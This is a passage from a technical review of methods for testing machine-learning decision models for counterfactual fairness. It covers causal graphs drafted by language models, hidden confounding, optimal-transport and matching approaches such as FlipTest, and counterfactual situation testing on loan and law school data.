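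There were 12 reference graphs, and each model saw every graph's variables in five different orders, which makes 60 attempts per model.

| Model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 6 Astra | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.3% |
| Llama 3-8B | 11.7% |

The reference graphs are assumptions that people had reviewed, so a graph that matches one may still be wrong. Ten of the 12 were first drafted with a language model's help, which may have made them easier for language models to recover. Astra matched the reference graph in 92 per cent of attempts on those ten and 50 per cent on the two based on real surveys, though two graphs are too few for a firm comparison.

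All nine of Astra's misses came from two graphs. In a graph about employment, Astra put the type of employer before weekly hours, while the reference had them the other way round. Both orders are plausible, and both make the two features descendants of sex, so a full counterfactual test would recompute both features either way. The other graph was about content moderation, with the author's language as the sensitive attribute. The reference treated message content as an effect of language, but Astra made it a background variable in three of five attempts. A test based on Astra's graph would copy content that a test based on the reference would change. "Message content" could mean either the idea the author had in mind or the words they posted, so defining the variables might well have prevented this error.

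Because the program always draws every forward arrow, the study does not measure whether a model can identify which arrows are absent. Okanović and colleagues recommend treating Astra's graphs as proposals for a user or expert to review. A tester could also take only the causal order from a language model and use a discovery algorithm to determine which of the permitted arrows the data support.

### Hidden common causes

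LiNGAM, BOSS and the proofs of Zuo and colleagues all assume that no unrecorded factor affects two features at once. Family wealth could easily break this assumption in the loan example, by helping people into better-paid jobs and also adding to their savings. The original savings equation was

$$\text{savings} = 5 - 2A + 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U_2$$

Suppose the true equation is instead

$$\text{savings} = 17 - 4A + 0.1 \times \text{salary} + U_2$$

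and that wealth links the two background terms, so that $U_2$ is higher by 0.2 on average for each extra unit of $U_1$. The two models then predict the same average savings for every combination of sex and salary. If the background terms are normal with suitable spreads, they predict exactly the same data. They nevertheless give the rejected applicant different scores:

| Effects of sex carried over | Score without hidden wealth | Score with hidden wealth |
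|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on savings only | 95 | 99 |
| Effect on salary, and through it on savings | 107 | 103 |
| All | 111 | 111 |

The full counterfactual is the same in both models because wealth does not affect sex, and the total changes still equal the gaps between the group averages. The path-specific scores differ because the models divide the effect on savings differently. The decisions happen to stay the same at the bank's cut-off of 108, but if the cut-off were 97 and the tester accepted lending based on salary, the bank would pass under the first model and fail under the second.

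A tester cannot determine the strength of a hidden cause from the data, and can only ask how strong it would have to be to change the verdict. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues represent hidden causes as correlations between background terms. The analyst uses judgement to set a limit on these correlations, and the method searches within that limit for the ones that make a supposedly fair predictor most unfair. If the unfairness stays small up to a correlation that experts consider implausibly strong, the original verdict is reasonably safe.

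Their method covers only hidden causes shared by features other than the sensitive attribute. *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) calls this a restriction and derives bounds on causal fairness measures under several kinds of hidden cause. Auditors can apply these bounds to a finished model.

In a simpler check, Kareem and Çeliktaş added an artificial hidden cause with two possible values to their model, increased its strength in steps, and recalculated the Causal Harm Rate each time. For the data with direct discrimination, the lower end of the interval was still about 0.21 at the greatest strength, above their limit of 0.05. This makes the finding of discrimination more convincing, although the check covers only one form of hidden cause.

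### Requiring fairness under several models

When a few serious candidates remain, the tester can require the model to be fair under each of them. Russell and colleagues use an approximate version of counterfactual fairness for this, because exact fairness is too strict. Each additional causal model generates different counterfactuals and so adds new constraints, and in the limit only a predictor that gives everyone the same output can satisfy them all. Their condition for each candidate is

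$$P\left(\left|f(X_{A \leftarrow a}, a) - f(X_{A \leftarrow a'}, a')\right| \le \epsilon \;\middle|\; X = x, A = a\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $X_{A \leftarrow a'}$ are the features as they would have been with the attribute set to $a'$. The predictions for a person and their counterfactual may differ by at most $\epsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$. If a candidate gives each person a single counterfactual, $\delta$ is zero.

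Russell and colleagues use this to train fair predictors, but it works equally well as a test. They tried it on law school records with two rival models of how race affects grades and entrance exam scores. In one model, grades and exam scores have separate background terms, while in the other a student's unobserved knowledge affects both. They accepted a predictor once the condition held for 95 per cent of individuals under both models. The predictor's accuracy fell as they made $\epsilon$ smaller.

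They argue against giving each causal model a probability and averaging the fair predictions, because the averaged prediction could be unfair to a particular person under every model. A regulator may also want to know the worst case. The artificial data of Valério and colleagues illustrate the problem for tests. The mean switch rate is 0.205, but under some graphs more than half of the negative decisions change.

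Under a worst-case rule, a single absurd graph can produce a failure, so whoever lists the candidate graphs has great power over the result. The list should therefore include only graphs that somebody is prepared to defend, which would exclude any in which marriage determines gender. If the tester reports the result for each graph separately, the bank and the applicant can see which arrow they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

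## Generating counterfactuals without a full causal model

Many testers have no structural equations they would defend, and some have no causal graph either. But they usually have records of people from both groups, which they can use to map one group's distribution onto the other's, either all at once or one feature at a time, or to find a similar real person in the other group. They can also use a language model to rewrite a person's record. All four methods produce a complete second record, but each relies on an assumption in place of the equations.

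### Pairing two groups at the lowest total cost

*Optimal transport* is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For a single feature, it amounts to keeping everyone's rank. Suppose the 30th percentile of salaries, in thousands, is 40 among a bank's female applicants and 46 among its male applicants. A woman who earns 40 is then mapped to a man who earns 46. The general rule is

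$$T(x) = F_m^{-1}(F_w(x))$$

where $F_w(x)$ is the share of women who earn $x$ or less, and $F_m^{-1}$ turns that share back into a salary using the men's distribution.

Pairing people in order of pay also minimizes the total squared difference in pay. If two women earn 40 and 50 and two men earn 46 and 60, pairing them in order gives differences of 6 and 10, whose squares add up to 136. Pairing them the other way gives differences of 20 and 4, whose squares add up to 416. Under this rule, the pay gap can vary by rank. If the 90th percentile is 80 for women and 104 for men, a woman at that rank gains 24, while the woman at the 30th percentile gains only 6.

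With several features, there is no single way to rank people, so the tester has to choose a measure of distance. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) adds up the differences between two people across features and squares the total. It needs a sample from each group and the ability to run the model under test, but no causal graph. Its exact version pairs every woman with a different man so that the sum of these squared distances is as small as possible.

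Exact pairing is slow for large samples and gives no counterpart for a woman outside the sample. It is also unstable, because a different sample can give the same woman a very different counterpart. Black and colleagues therefore train a generative adversarial network, the kind of model that LIMI uses. Its generator $G$ takes a woman's record $x$ and returns a man's, and is trained to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x D(G(x)) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_x c(x, G(x))$$

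The first term is high when the second network, $D$, can distinguish the generated records from those of real men. The second term is the average cost of the change, weighted by $\lambda$.

The tester then runs the model on each woman's record and on her counterpart's. The women who get a different decision from their counterparts make up the *flipset*. It has a negative part (rejected women with accepted counterparts) and a positive part (accepted women with rejected counterparts). For each part, FlipTest also ranks the features by how much, and how consistently, they differ between the women and their counterparts.

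In one experiment, Black and colleagues tested a hiring model trained to equalize hiring rates. It hired 30 per cent of women and 27 per cent of men, so comparing the rates shows little. But among 10,000 women, FlipTest found 715 disadvantaged women, in the negative part, and 1,215 advantaged women, in the positive part. The disadvantaged women tended to have shorter hair than average, and the advantaged women longer hair. The model had indeed learned to reward long hair as a proxy for sex.

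Some flips are noise caused by errors in the map. Black and colleagues mapped a distribution to itself, where a perfect map would change nobody, and got 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, each about 3 per cent of the data. They had chosen an unusually complicated classifier to bring out such errors.

### What the number of flips can show

The size and membership of each part of the flipset are useful to examine, but the difference between the two sizes adds no information beyond the groups' approval rates. Suppose a bank approves 35 of 100 women and 44 of 100 men. However a program pairs the women with the men, the negative part will have nine more people than the positive part. Black and colleagues prove the special case that the two parts are the same size exactly when the approval rates are equal.

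Equal approval rates between two groups do not establish counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study a model in which a student's ability can be recovered from their record. The counterfactual keeps that ability but redraws all other random influences. Counterfactual fairness then requires the predictions for the two groups to have the same distribution at every level of ability, not just overall.

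This also affects how to read FlipTest's best-known comparison with a causal model. Black and colleagues used FlipTest and Kusner and colleagues' causal model to generate counterparts for Black applicants in the law school records. They tested a classifier that predicts whether a student will finish the first year in the top half of the class. The causal model produced 811 flips and FlipTest produced 835, all in the same direction. They conclude that FlipTest can give nearly identical results without a causal model.

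The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any method that turns the Black applicants' distribution into the white applicants' distribution must produce the same net number of flips, whichever individuals it pairs. Nobody flipped the other way here, so the net number is also the total. Two methods could agree on this number and still disagree about which applicants the model treats unfairly. In fact, FlipTest's flipset contained applicants with higher grades and test scores than the causal model's flipset did.

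### When transport gives the causal answer

In the loan example, whole-record transport produces the exact counterfactuals. Under the structural equations, changing a woman to a man raises her salary by 10 and her savings by 5, so the men's distribution is the women's distribution shifted by those amounts. The optimal transport map is the same shift. The rejected applicant, with a salary of 55 and savings of 18, gets a counterpart with 65 and 23, whom the bank approves.

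*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) shows that transport with squared straight-line distance recovers structural counterfactuals when the equations are linear. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) extends this result to linear models whose graphs contain loops. In both cases, the equations add each background factor as a separate term. The tester must also map between the distributions that an intervention on the attribute would produce. Observed groups meet this condition if nothing in the model causes the attribute and the way people entered the records has not distorted the groups.

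Outside the linear case, whole-record transport rarely matches the structural counterfactual. De Lara and Ganassali prove that in a model without loops, the two match only if each feature's new value depends only on its own old value and never falls as that old value rises. Suppose men save 0.5 of each extra unit of salary and women save 0.3. A woman's savings as a man then depend on her salary as well as her savings, so whole-record transport gives the wrong counterparts.

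Another problem arises when the attribute has three or more values. In a structural causal model, changing a person from group 1 to group 2 and then to group 3 gives the same record as changing them directly to group 3. Optimal transport does not guarantee this, and for some data, no structural causal model could have produced the optimal maps. A tester who uses these maps to compare several ethnic groups may therefore be relying on counterfactuals that contradict one another.

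Transport also changes features that the attribute does not affect. If a bank's female customers are older than its male customers, the women's male counterparts will be younger, although changing a woman's sex would not change her age. Black and colleagues ran into this problem in Chicago police data. Among people labelled high-risk, the white subjects were all quite young, while the ages of the Black subjects varied more. FlipTest appears to have given some older Black subjects younger white counterparts, whom the model rated as riskier because of their age.

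Even a perfect transport map provides no way to test its assumption about individuals. De Lara's reversed salary equation fits the same data, and under it the rejected applicant would still earn 55 as a man. Transport would give her 65 whichever equation is correct.

A flip therefore shows that the model treats two matched records differently, where the matching keeps paired records as similar overall as the two groups allow. It doesn't show that sex caused the differences between the records. Black and colleagues say they do not aim to demonstrate a causal link. They see this partly as a strength, because the law on disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom does not require proof of such a link. They treat a flipset as a starting point for further investigation.

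### Transport one feature at a time

A tester who knows the causal graph but not the equations can apply the percentile rule to each feature in turn. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, call this *sequential transport*. The program takes records from both groups and a graph, and puts the features in an order where causes come before effects. For each feature it does the following:

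1. It finds the person's percentile among members of their own group whose values for that feature's parents are similar to theirs.
2. It finds the value at the same percentile in the other group, among people whose parent values are similar to the person's *new* parent values.

For the rejected applicant, the program first changes salary from 55 to 65, then changes savings. Women who earn 55 save 19.5 on average, and she saves 1.5 less. If savings at a given salary are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, this puts her at the 31st percentile. Men who earn 65 save 24.5 on average, and the 31st percentile among them is 23. This matches the structural answer, although the program did not use the savings equation. Comparing her with men who earn 55 would have given only 20.

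The percentile serves as a background factor. Finding it is a form of abduction, and looking up the value at that percentile in the other group is a form of prediction. The R package fairadapt, by Plečko and Meinshausen, also uses *quantile preservation* but estimates the percentiles by quantile regression, which models how each percentile of a feature depends on its parents.

De Lara and Ganassali give conditions under which feature-by-feature transport is exactly right. The graph must have no loops, the program must process the features in the correct order, the background factors must be independent of one another, and each feature must either always rise or always fall as its own background factor increases. These conditions are much weaker than linearity, since they allow the effect of sex to vary with rank and salary. For data with continuous features, these maps always reproduce the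 counterfactuals of at least one loop-free causal model, but it may not be the true one, as the reversed salary equation shows.

The causal order of the features can affect the counterfactual score. Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated a person with two features and a score of 18.2 per cent. The person's counterfactual score was 61.4 per cent if the first feature caused the second, and 56.3 per cent if the second caused the first. In another simulation, with 500 people and two features that were unrelated within each group, adding a false causal arrow in either direction barely changed the counterfactuals.

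Real records usually have more features, many of them categorical. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets using models that did not receive the sensitive attribute. The numbers below are average changes in the predicted probability after changing Black students to white, women to men, and non-white defendants to white.

| Dataset and prediction | Attribute only | Whole-record transport | fairadapt | Sequential transport |
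|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school: above-median grade | 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Adult: income above 50,000 dollars | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 0 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The attribute-only test finds no effect in any of the three datasets, because the models do not receive the attribute. The other methods give very similar results on the law school records, which have only two features to convert, both numerical. On Adult, sequential transport gives about twice the effect that whole-record transport does. On COMPAS, whole-record transport suggests that non-white defendants would have received noticeably lower risk scores if they were white, while sequential transport shows no average change. The last two methods used the same graphs, so their results must differ because of how they estimate the new values.

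Categorical features are one likely source of problems. For a feature such as occupation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues estimate how common each category is among men with the woman's converted parent values, then draw one at random. This skips abduction, so her own occupation doesn't affect the result, and her occupation could change even if the program set the sensitive attribute to its existing value.

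The percentiles can also become unreliable when there is too little data. For example, if occupation depends on age, education, nationality and marital status, few people in either group will have similar values for all four.

A failure found this way supports a causal claim only as far as the tester can defend the graph and the assumption that people keep their rank. The method improves on hand-written equations by estimating the sizes of the effects from data.

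### Matching an applicant to a real person

Matching uses someone already in the records, while the other three methods can produce people who don't exist. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match credit applicants this way. The tester supplies records with known outcomes and a list of *financial features*. Each feature must reflect the ability to repay, be legal to use in lending, and not be a strong proxy for the protected attribute. Income and credit score qualify, but a home postcode does not.

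The program puts the financial features on a common scale. For each applicant, it finds the nearest person in the other group with the same recorded outcome, such as having repaid a loan. That person's whole record becomes the second record. If the nearest person is too far away, the program can leave the applicant unmatched.

The main advantage of matching is that the second record comes from a real person, so it cannot contain an impossible combination of features. Popoola and Sheppard describe the matched people as proxies for a causal counterfactual, and do not claim that the second record is a valid one.

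Matching tests something different from the other methods. If the program matches on both salary and savings, it will pair the rejected applicant with a man who earns about 55 and has saved about 18. The bank will reject him too, so the test passes, although transport and the structural equations both led to approval. Matching on salary and savings treats them as resolving variables, so the test excludes any effect of sex on pay. For the financial features, the match is close to the all-else-equal comparator of discrimination law.

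The choice of features can therefore determine the result. For Adult, Popoola and Sheppard count weekly hours and occupation category as financial features, but exclude education and marital status as possible demographic proxies. Another expert might well exclude occupation too, since it can depend on sex at least as much as education does. The program would then match some women with men in quite different jobs.

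Features that are not on the matching list come from a different person, so they can differ for reasons unrelated to sex. If the model uses postcodes and the matched man happens to live in a richer area, the decision may change because of where he lives. A single changed decision is therefore weak evidence that the model treats financially similar men and women differently. A consistent pattern across many close matches is better evidence, but it still does not show why the treatment differs.

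Requiring the same outcome is meant to ensure that the two people were equally creditworthy, but lenders learn whether someone repays only after approving a loan, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge. The requirement also prevents the program from matching a new applicant, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The distance limit can leave out people with no close counterpart, who may include the members of a disadvantaged group whose circumstances differ most from everyone else's.

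Popoola and Sheppard use the matches mainly to compare how much each feature contributed to the model's output for a person and for their match. They tested five standard methods for making models fairer on a German credit dataset. Under three of the methods, about 90 per cent of people received the same decision as their match but with different feature contributions, as did about 70 per cent under the other two. Some of that difference may arise because the matched people are not identical, and that part should shrink as the matches get closer.

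### Asking a language model to rewrite the record

A language model can write the second record without data on other people or a causal graph. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compared this approach with changing race alone in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They used Llama 3 8B, a language model small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card, which let them keep medical records off outside servers.

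The language model received a person's record and the allowed values for each feature, and generated a complete record of what that person's data would look like if their race were different. Its instructions were to change only features with a plausible causal path from race and to avoid stereotypes. A program checked that each answer used valid values, and the language model had up to five attempts to refine its answer.

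The prompt also asked for "minimal, realistic, actionable" changes. This instruction suits the different task of telling a rejected applicant what to change to be approved. A structural counterfactual does not need to be minimal. If race has a large effect on income, changing race should change income by a large amount. The instruction may therefore make the language model understate the effects of race.

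To check causal consistency, Anderson and colleagues ran LiNGAM on each dataset to learn which features cause which. They then counted the share of rewritten records that violated at least one of the learned parent-child relations:

| Dataset | Records rewritten | Violation rate | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTICalc (urinary tract infections in young children) | 398 | 31.9% | 271 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3,696 | 22.8% | 2,853 |

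Anderson and colleagues discarded every record that violated an arrow in the graph LiNGAM learned. The remaining records agree with that graph, but the graph could be wrong. LiNGAM assumes continuous features, and all seven UTICalc predictors are yes-or-no features. The arrows also don't show how much a child should change with its parent, and Anderson and colleagues do not define what counts as a violation. They call the check a practical proxy and do not treat it as evidence of exact causal effects.

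They then used both kinds of test pair to correct TabPFN v2, a model for tabular data, by *activation steering*. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally. The difference between the activations for the two records in a pair gives a direction associated with race, and adding a multiple of this direction to the network's activations can make its predictions depend less on race. The table shows how accuracy and the effect of race on the predicted probability changed at the steering strength they selected.

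| Test pairs used to find the direction | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, race only | UTICalc | −0.154 | −0.055 |
| UTICalc, race only | COMPAS | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| COMPAS, race only | UTICalc | −0.125 | −0.010* |
| COMPAS, race only | COMPAS | +0.165 | −0.025* |
| UTICalc, language model | UTICalc | −0.021 | 0 |
| UTICalc, language model | COMPAS | −0.018 | −0.020 |
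| COMPAS, language model | UTICalc | −0.088 | 0 |
| COMPAS, language model | COMPAS | −0.046 | −0.006* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Pairs that differed only in race mostly gave larger reductions, but they also lowered accuracy more, and in one case they greatly increased the effect of race. Anderson and colleagues suggest that changing race alone creates unrealistic records, so the direction partly captures how unrealistic the records are. They also note that the two sets differed in size and filtering, which could explain some of the gap.

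These results show how well each kind of pair works for correcting a model, but not which kind finds more discrimination or whether the rewritten records are close to true counterfactuals. A better test of the records would use simulated people whose counterfactuals are known, as Sinnott and colleagues did for their own method.

Instead of structural equations, this approach relies on the language model having learned the right causal knowledge from its training text and applying it consistently. When changing women's records to men's, the model may raise one woman's salary but leave a similar woman's unchanged, and with random sampling it may rewrite the same record differently on different runs. If a language model proposes a causal graph instead, the same graph applies to everyone and testers can inspect it. When the model rewrites records directly, testers have to compare the two versions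 of each record to see what causal assumptions it applied.

If the decision changes, the tester knows only that the model under test responds to the edits. To claim that race caused the change, the tester would have to justify every edit, including its size. This is feasible for a few important cases, where an expert can review the changed features one by one. For thousands of records, it would probably be easier to write down the equations of a full causal model.

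## Deciding whether a test pair shows discrimination

However the tester obtains the second record, the model produces an output for each record in the pair, and the oracle determines whether the two outputs count as a failure.

### Changed decisions and changed scores

The simplest oracle checks whether the decision changes. Du and Chen run the model on both records and, if the outcomes differ, count both as individual discriminatory instances. This rule needs no threshold, but it ignores which sex the change favors. A pair fails if a bank rejects a woman but would approve her as a man, and also if it approves her but would reject her as a man. When Alvarez and Ruggieri look for discrimination against women, they count only the first case. Valério and colleagues also separate the two directions, using a switch rate for each.

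Whether the decision changes is also a poor measure of the size of the effect. In the loan example, changing a woman to a man adds 20 points to her score, and the cut-off is 108. The test therefore fails only for women who score at least 88 but less than 108, although being a woman lowers every woman's score by the same 20 points.

A tester who can see the scores can compare them and fail a pair if they differ by more than a tolerance. In the example, every woman fails with a tolerance of 5 points and passes with a tolerance of 25. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish whether a difference exists from whether it is large enough to be unacceptable. They study gaps between groups, but the distinction applies to pairs too. If the model has no randomness, the tester knows the exact difference in scores and only has to decide whether it is acceptable. The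 tolerance has to be based on what the score is used for. For example, if a lender sets interest rates from a predicted risk of default, the tolerance could be the largest change in risk that leaves the rate the same. The tester should set the tolerance before seeing any results, because one chosen afterwards can be picked to produce either verdict.

The oracle needs a second tolerance when the counterfactual is a distribution. Take the woman who rents her home but would have had a 25 per cent chance of owning one as a man. If the bank lends only to homeowners, it rejects her but would approve her counterfactual with a probability of 25 per cent. This test pair fails the strict definition. The approximate version from Russell and colleagues accepts a difference if its probability is at most a tolerance $\delta$, so the pair passes if the tester sets $\delta$ to 0.3 and fails at 0.2.

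### Why a borderline pair is weak evidence

The rejected applicant's counterfactual scores 111, only three points above the cut-off, so a small error in the equations could have produced this failure.

The precision of the computer's arithmetic can change a decision if the score is closer to the cut-off than the numerical error. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested this by changing only the precision and keeping the model, the records and the cut-off fixed. They used a small language model to make 204,204 yes-or-no decisions from four public datasets. A faster, less precise setting changed 41 of these decisions on one graphics card and 39 on another, and only about 22 decisions changed on both. Such flips were rare, but they happen near the decision boundary, which is where some generators steer their records. The tester should at least run both records of a pair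 on the same hardware with the same settings.

Alvarez and Ruggieri object that a single comparison cannot show whether the applicant's treatment is an exception or part of a pattern. Courts often ask for some measure of uncertainty before they accept that a difference is more than chance. Sending the bank the same application repeatedly would not provide one, because a model without randomness gives the same answer every time. They instead compare how the bank treated people similar to the applicant with how it treated people similar to her counterfactual.

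### Counterfactual situation testing

*Situation testing* is a legal tool that compares how a decision-maker treats similar people from different groups. The usual version for datasets takes a complainant, finds the women and the men whose records most resemble hers, and compares how often the decision-maker rejected each group. Both groups have roughly her salary and savings, so this is the all-else-equal comparison again. Alvarez and Ruggieri's *counterfactual situation testing* changes where the search for men begins:

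1. Compute the complainant's counterfactual record from the structural equations.
2. Find the $k$ women whose records are nearest to her actual record. This is the control group.
3. Find the $k$ men whose records are nearest to her counterfactual record. This is the test group.
4. Subtract the share of the test group that the bank rejected from the share of the control group that it rejected.

For the rejected loan applicant, the control group consists of women who earn about 55 and have saved about 18, and the test group consists of men who earn about 65 and have saved about 23. Alvarez and Ruggieri use higher figures for the men because, if a woman has to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, comparing her with men on that salary ignores her extra effort.

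Everyone in the two groups is a real applicant with a real decision. The program uses the invented record only to find applicants, so the tester doesn't have to run the model on that record.

The program measures the distance between two records by averaging the differences between their features, leaving out the sensitive attribute and the decision. For a numeric feature, the difference is a fraction of the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they do not. Two people with different occupations are therefore as far apart on that feature as the lowest and highest earners are on salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the distance measure as something the tester can replace.

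Let $p_c$ be the rejection rate in the control group and $p_t$ the rate in the test group. The program flags the complainant if

$$\Delta p = p_c - p_t > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference the tester will accept, normally zero. To show how far chance could explain the difference, Alvarez and Ruggieri add a one-sided confidence interval. It has no upper limit and starts at $\Delta p - m$. With $q_c$ and $q_t$ for the approval rates in the two groups, the margin $m$ is

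$$m = z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_c q_c + p_t q_t}{k}}$$

For a 5 per cent significance level, $z_\alpha$ is about 1.645. The result is statistically significant if the lower end of the interval is above $\tau$.

Suppose $k = 15$, and the bank rejected 12 of the 15 women and 6 of the 15 men. The rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so the difference is 0.40. The margin is

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{15}} \approx 0.27$$

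and the lower end of the interval is about 0.13. This is above zero, so the result is significant. If the bank had rejected 9 of the men, the difference would be 0.20 and the margin would still be 0.27. The program would flag the complainant, but the result would not be significant.

The interval also helps when the tester accepts some difference. Tang and colleagues distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse mistake, and screening for one, where missing a violation is worse. A tester who accepts differences of up to 0.05 can certify a violation in the first example, because even the lower end of the interval exceeds 0.05. If the tester accepts differences of up to 0.2, the same data show a disparity but do not establish that it is too large. They might still justify a closer look at the bank.

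### Results on loans and law school admissions

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. In their equations, being a woman lowers annual salary by 15,000 dollars on average and lowers the account balance both directly and through salary. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000 dollars. This rule does not use sex, but by these equations being a woman lowers an applicant's total by about 43,500 dollars on average.

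The experiments also used the law school records, with an invented admissions rule that combines grades and entrance exam scores and admits only 2.3 per cent of applicants. The table gives the number of people each method flagged with $k = 15$ and $\tau = 0$, with statistically significant cases in brackets. The plain check is the changed-decision oracle, restricted to people whom the model rejects but would accept after the change. The third method adds the complainant to the control group and her counterfactual to the test group, so each group has 16 members.

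| Method | Loans, sex | Law school, race | Law school, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
| The same, with the pair included | 420 (272) | 286 (244) | 99 (54) |
| Plain counterfactual fairness check | 376 (241) | 231 (190) | 56 (20) |

On the loan data, the 288 cases include all 55 that ordinary situation testing found. In the cases that only the counterfactual version found, the bank had rejected 92 per cent of the women in the control groups. Ordinary situation testing found no disadvantage because it compared these women with men on almost the same average salary, about 86,000 dollars, and the bank had rejected 99 per cent of those men. The men near the counterfactuals earned about 97,000 dollars on average, and the bank had rejected only 5 per cent of them.

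For sex in the law school data, the ordinary and counterfactual versions found almost the same number of cases. This is probably because changing an applicant's sex hardly alters their predicted grades and scores, so both versions search for men with nearly the same grades and scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri also found that testing for race and sex separately missed most of the cases found by testing for them together.

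Including the pair raises the number of flagged women in the loan data from 288 to 420, but the number of significant cases stays at 272. In one of the extra cases, the bank rejected the complainant and all 15 women near her. It would have approved her counterfactual, an invented record just on the approval side of the cut-off, so the pair fails the plain check. But the bank rejected all 15 of the real men near that counterfactual. The difference between the groups is therefore one in 16, or 0.06, and comes entirely from the invented record. The interval starts at −0.04, so the difference is not significant.

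### How a model can pass the plain check and still be flagged

Alvarez and Ruggieri prove that neither test implies the other. Consider a woman in the loan example who scores 87. As a man she would score 107, and the bank would reject her either way, so the model passes the plain check for her. Suppose the bank also rejected all 15 women with records like hers. The 15 men nearest to her counterfactual score around 107, and perhaps seven of them reach 108 and get the loan. The rejection rates are then 1 for the women and 0.53 for the men. The difference is 0.47, with a lower bound of about 0.25, and the program flags her.

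This flag is reasonable. Being a woman lowers her score by 20 points, and the plain check missed this only because the cut-off is 108 rather than 107. But a tester who can see the scores would find the same 20 points by comparing 87 with 107, without looking for neighbours. The neighbours are most useful when the tester can see only yes-or-no decisions.

Conversely, if the pair gets different decisions but the bank rejected the women and the men at about the same rate, the plain check fails even though the difference between the groups may be within the tolerance.

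In the loan experiment, the version that includes the pair flagged every woman who failed the plain check and 44 women who passed it. According to the published averages, none of these 44 women's test groups contained a rejection, so the bank must have approved all 44 counterfactuals. It must have approved the women too, because any it rejected would have failed the plain check. The program flagged them because the bank had rejected about five of the 16 women in the average control group. That may well be evidence of discrimination against those five, but the 44 women got their loans and have no grounds for complaint. Because the method calculates the difference for everyone, whatever decision they received, a tester who wants a list of possible victims should keep only the people the bank rejected.

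### How far to trust the flags

Alvarez and Ruggieri present the larger number of cases as a strength of their method, but a method can find more cases either by detecting more real discrimination or by raising more false alarms. Nobody has an independent record of who suffered discrimination, which would be needed to tell the two apart. Even in the simulation, where Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the equations, whether a particular woman counts as a victim depends on the definition of discrimination.

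Ordinary situation testing gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect. Neither the bank's rule nor the law school's uses sex, so a man and a woman with identical records always get the same decision. Any difference the test finds can arise only because the neighbours' records are not quite identical and some lie on the other side of the cut-off. The same search on the loan data found 45 cases of women being favoured and 55 of women being disadvantaged. It labelled 41 of the 45 and 44 of the 55 as significant, so the interval evidently does not protect against imperfect matching. The 77 law school cases for sex are errors of the same kind, which makes the 78 that the counterfactual version found hard to interpret.

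One problem is that the formula is meant for a random sample, but the program chose the neighbours because they were near. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the equations. If the equations give the wrong effect of sex on salary, the program starts its search for men in the wrong place, and all 15 it finds are the wrong men.

The formula fails when the rates are 1 and 0, because both products under the square root are then zero and the interval has no width. In one loan case, the bank rejected everyone in the control group and nobody in the test group, and the two-sided interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The formula would give the same interval for $k = 1$, so a single rejected woman and a single approved man would count as certain proof. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples. Another common correction adds one approval and one rejection to each group before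 calculating. With 15 people in each group and rates of 1 and 0, the lower bound becomes about 0.75, which is still strong evidence. With one person in each group, it falls to about −0.30.

The results also depend on $k$. On the loan data, the counterfactual version flagged 288 women at $k = 15$ and 534 at $k = 250$. As $k$ grows, the groups include people less like the complainant or her counterfactual, and the difference approaches the overall gap in rejection rates between women and men. If each group contained everybody, every woman would have the same difference, and the program would flag either all of them or none. The tester therefore needs to choose $k$ before seeing the results. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect a court or a statistical calculation to set it, and note that 30 is a common size in situation tests done by hand.

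The tolerance $\tau$ matters just as much. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 at $k = 30$ reduced the number of women flagged with the pair included from 434 to 309, below the plain check's 376. The complainant and her counterfactual are each one person in a group of 31, so when the decision changes between them, the difference moves by only 0.03. That can trigger a flag when the tolerance is zero but not when it is 0.05. The claim that the method finds more cases than the plain check therefore depends on using small groups or a tolerance of zero.

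The program runs a separate test for each of the 1,712 women, and each test risks a false alarm. Alvarez and Ruggieri adjust the significance level for the number of sensitive attributes but not for the number of complainants. Tang and colleagues combine their test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. Their guarantee covers groups that do not overlap, but two similar women will share many neighbours.

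A tester can also measure false alarms directly. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, note that even a fair system will by chance give some people worse outcomes than comparable people elsewhere. In their simulated cities, an audit that borrowed its threshold from another population flagged up to 21.0 per cent of fair systems. They then generated fair decisions for each city's own residents and set its threshold according to how large the disparity became by chance. This cut the false alarm rate to between 3.4 and 6.2 per cent, close to the intended 5, while detection of unfair systems fell only from 27.4 to 22.4 per cent.

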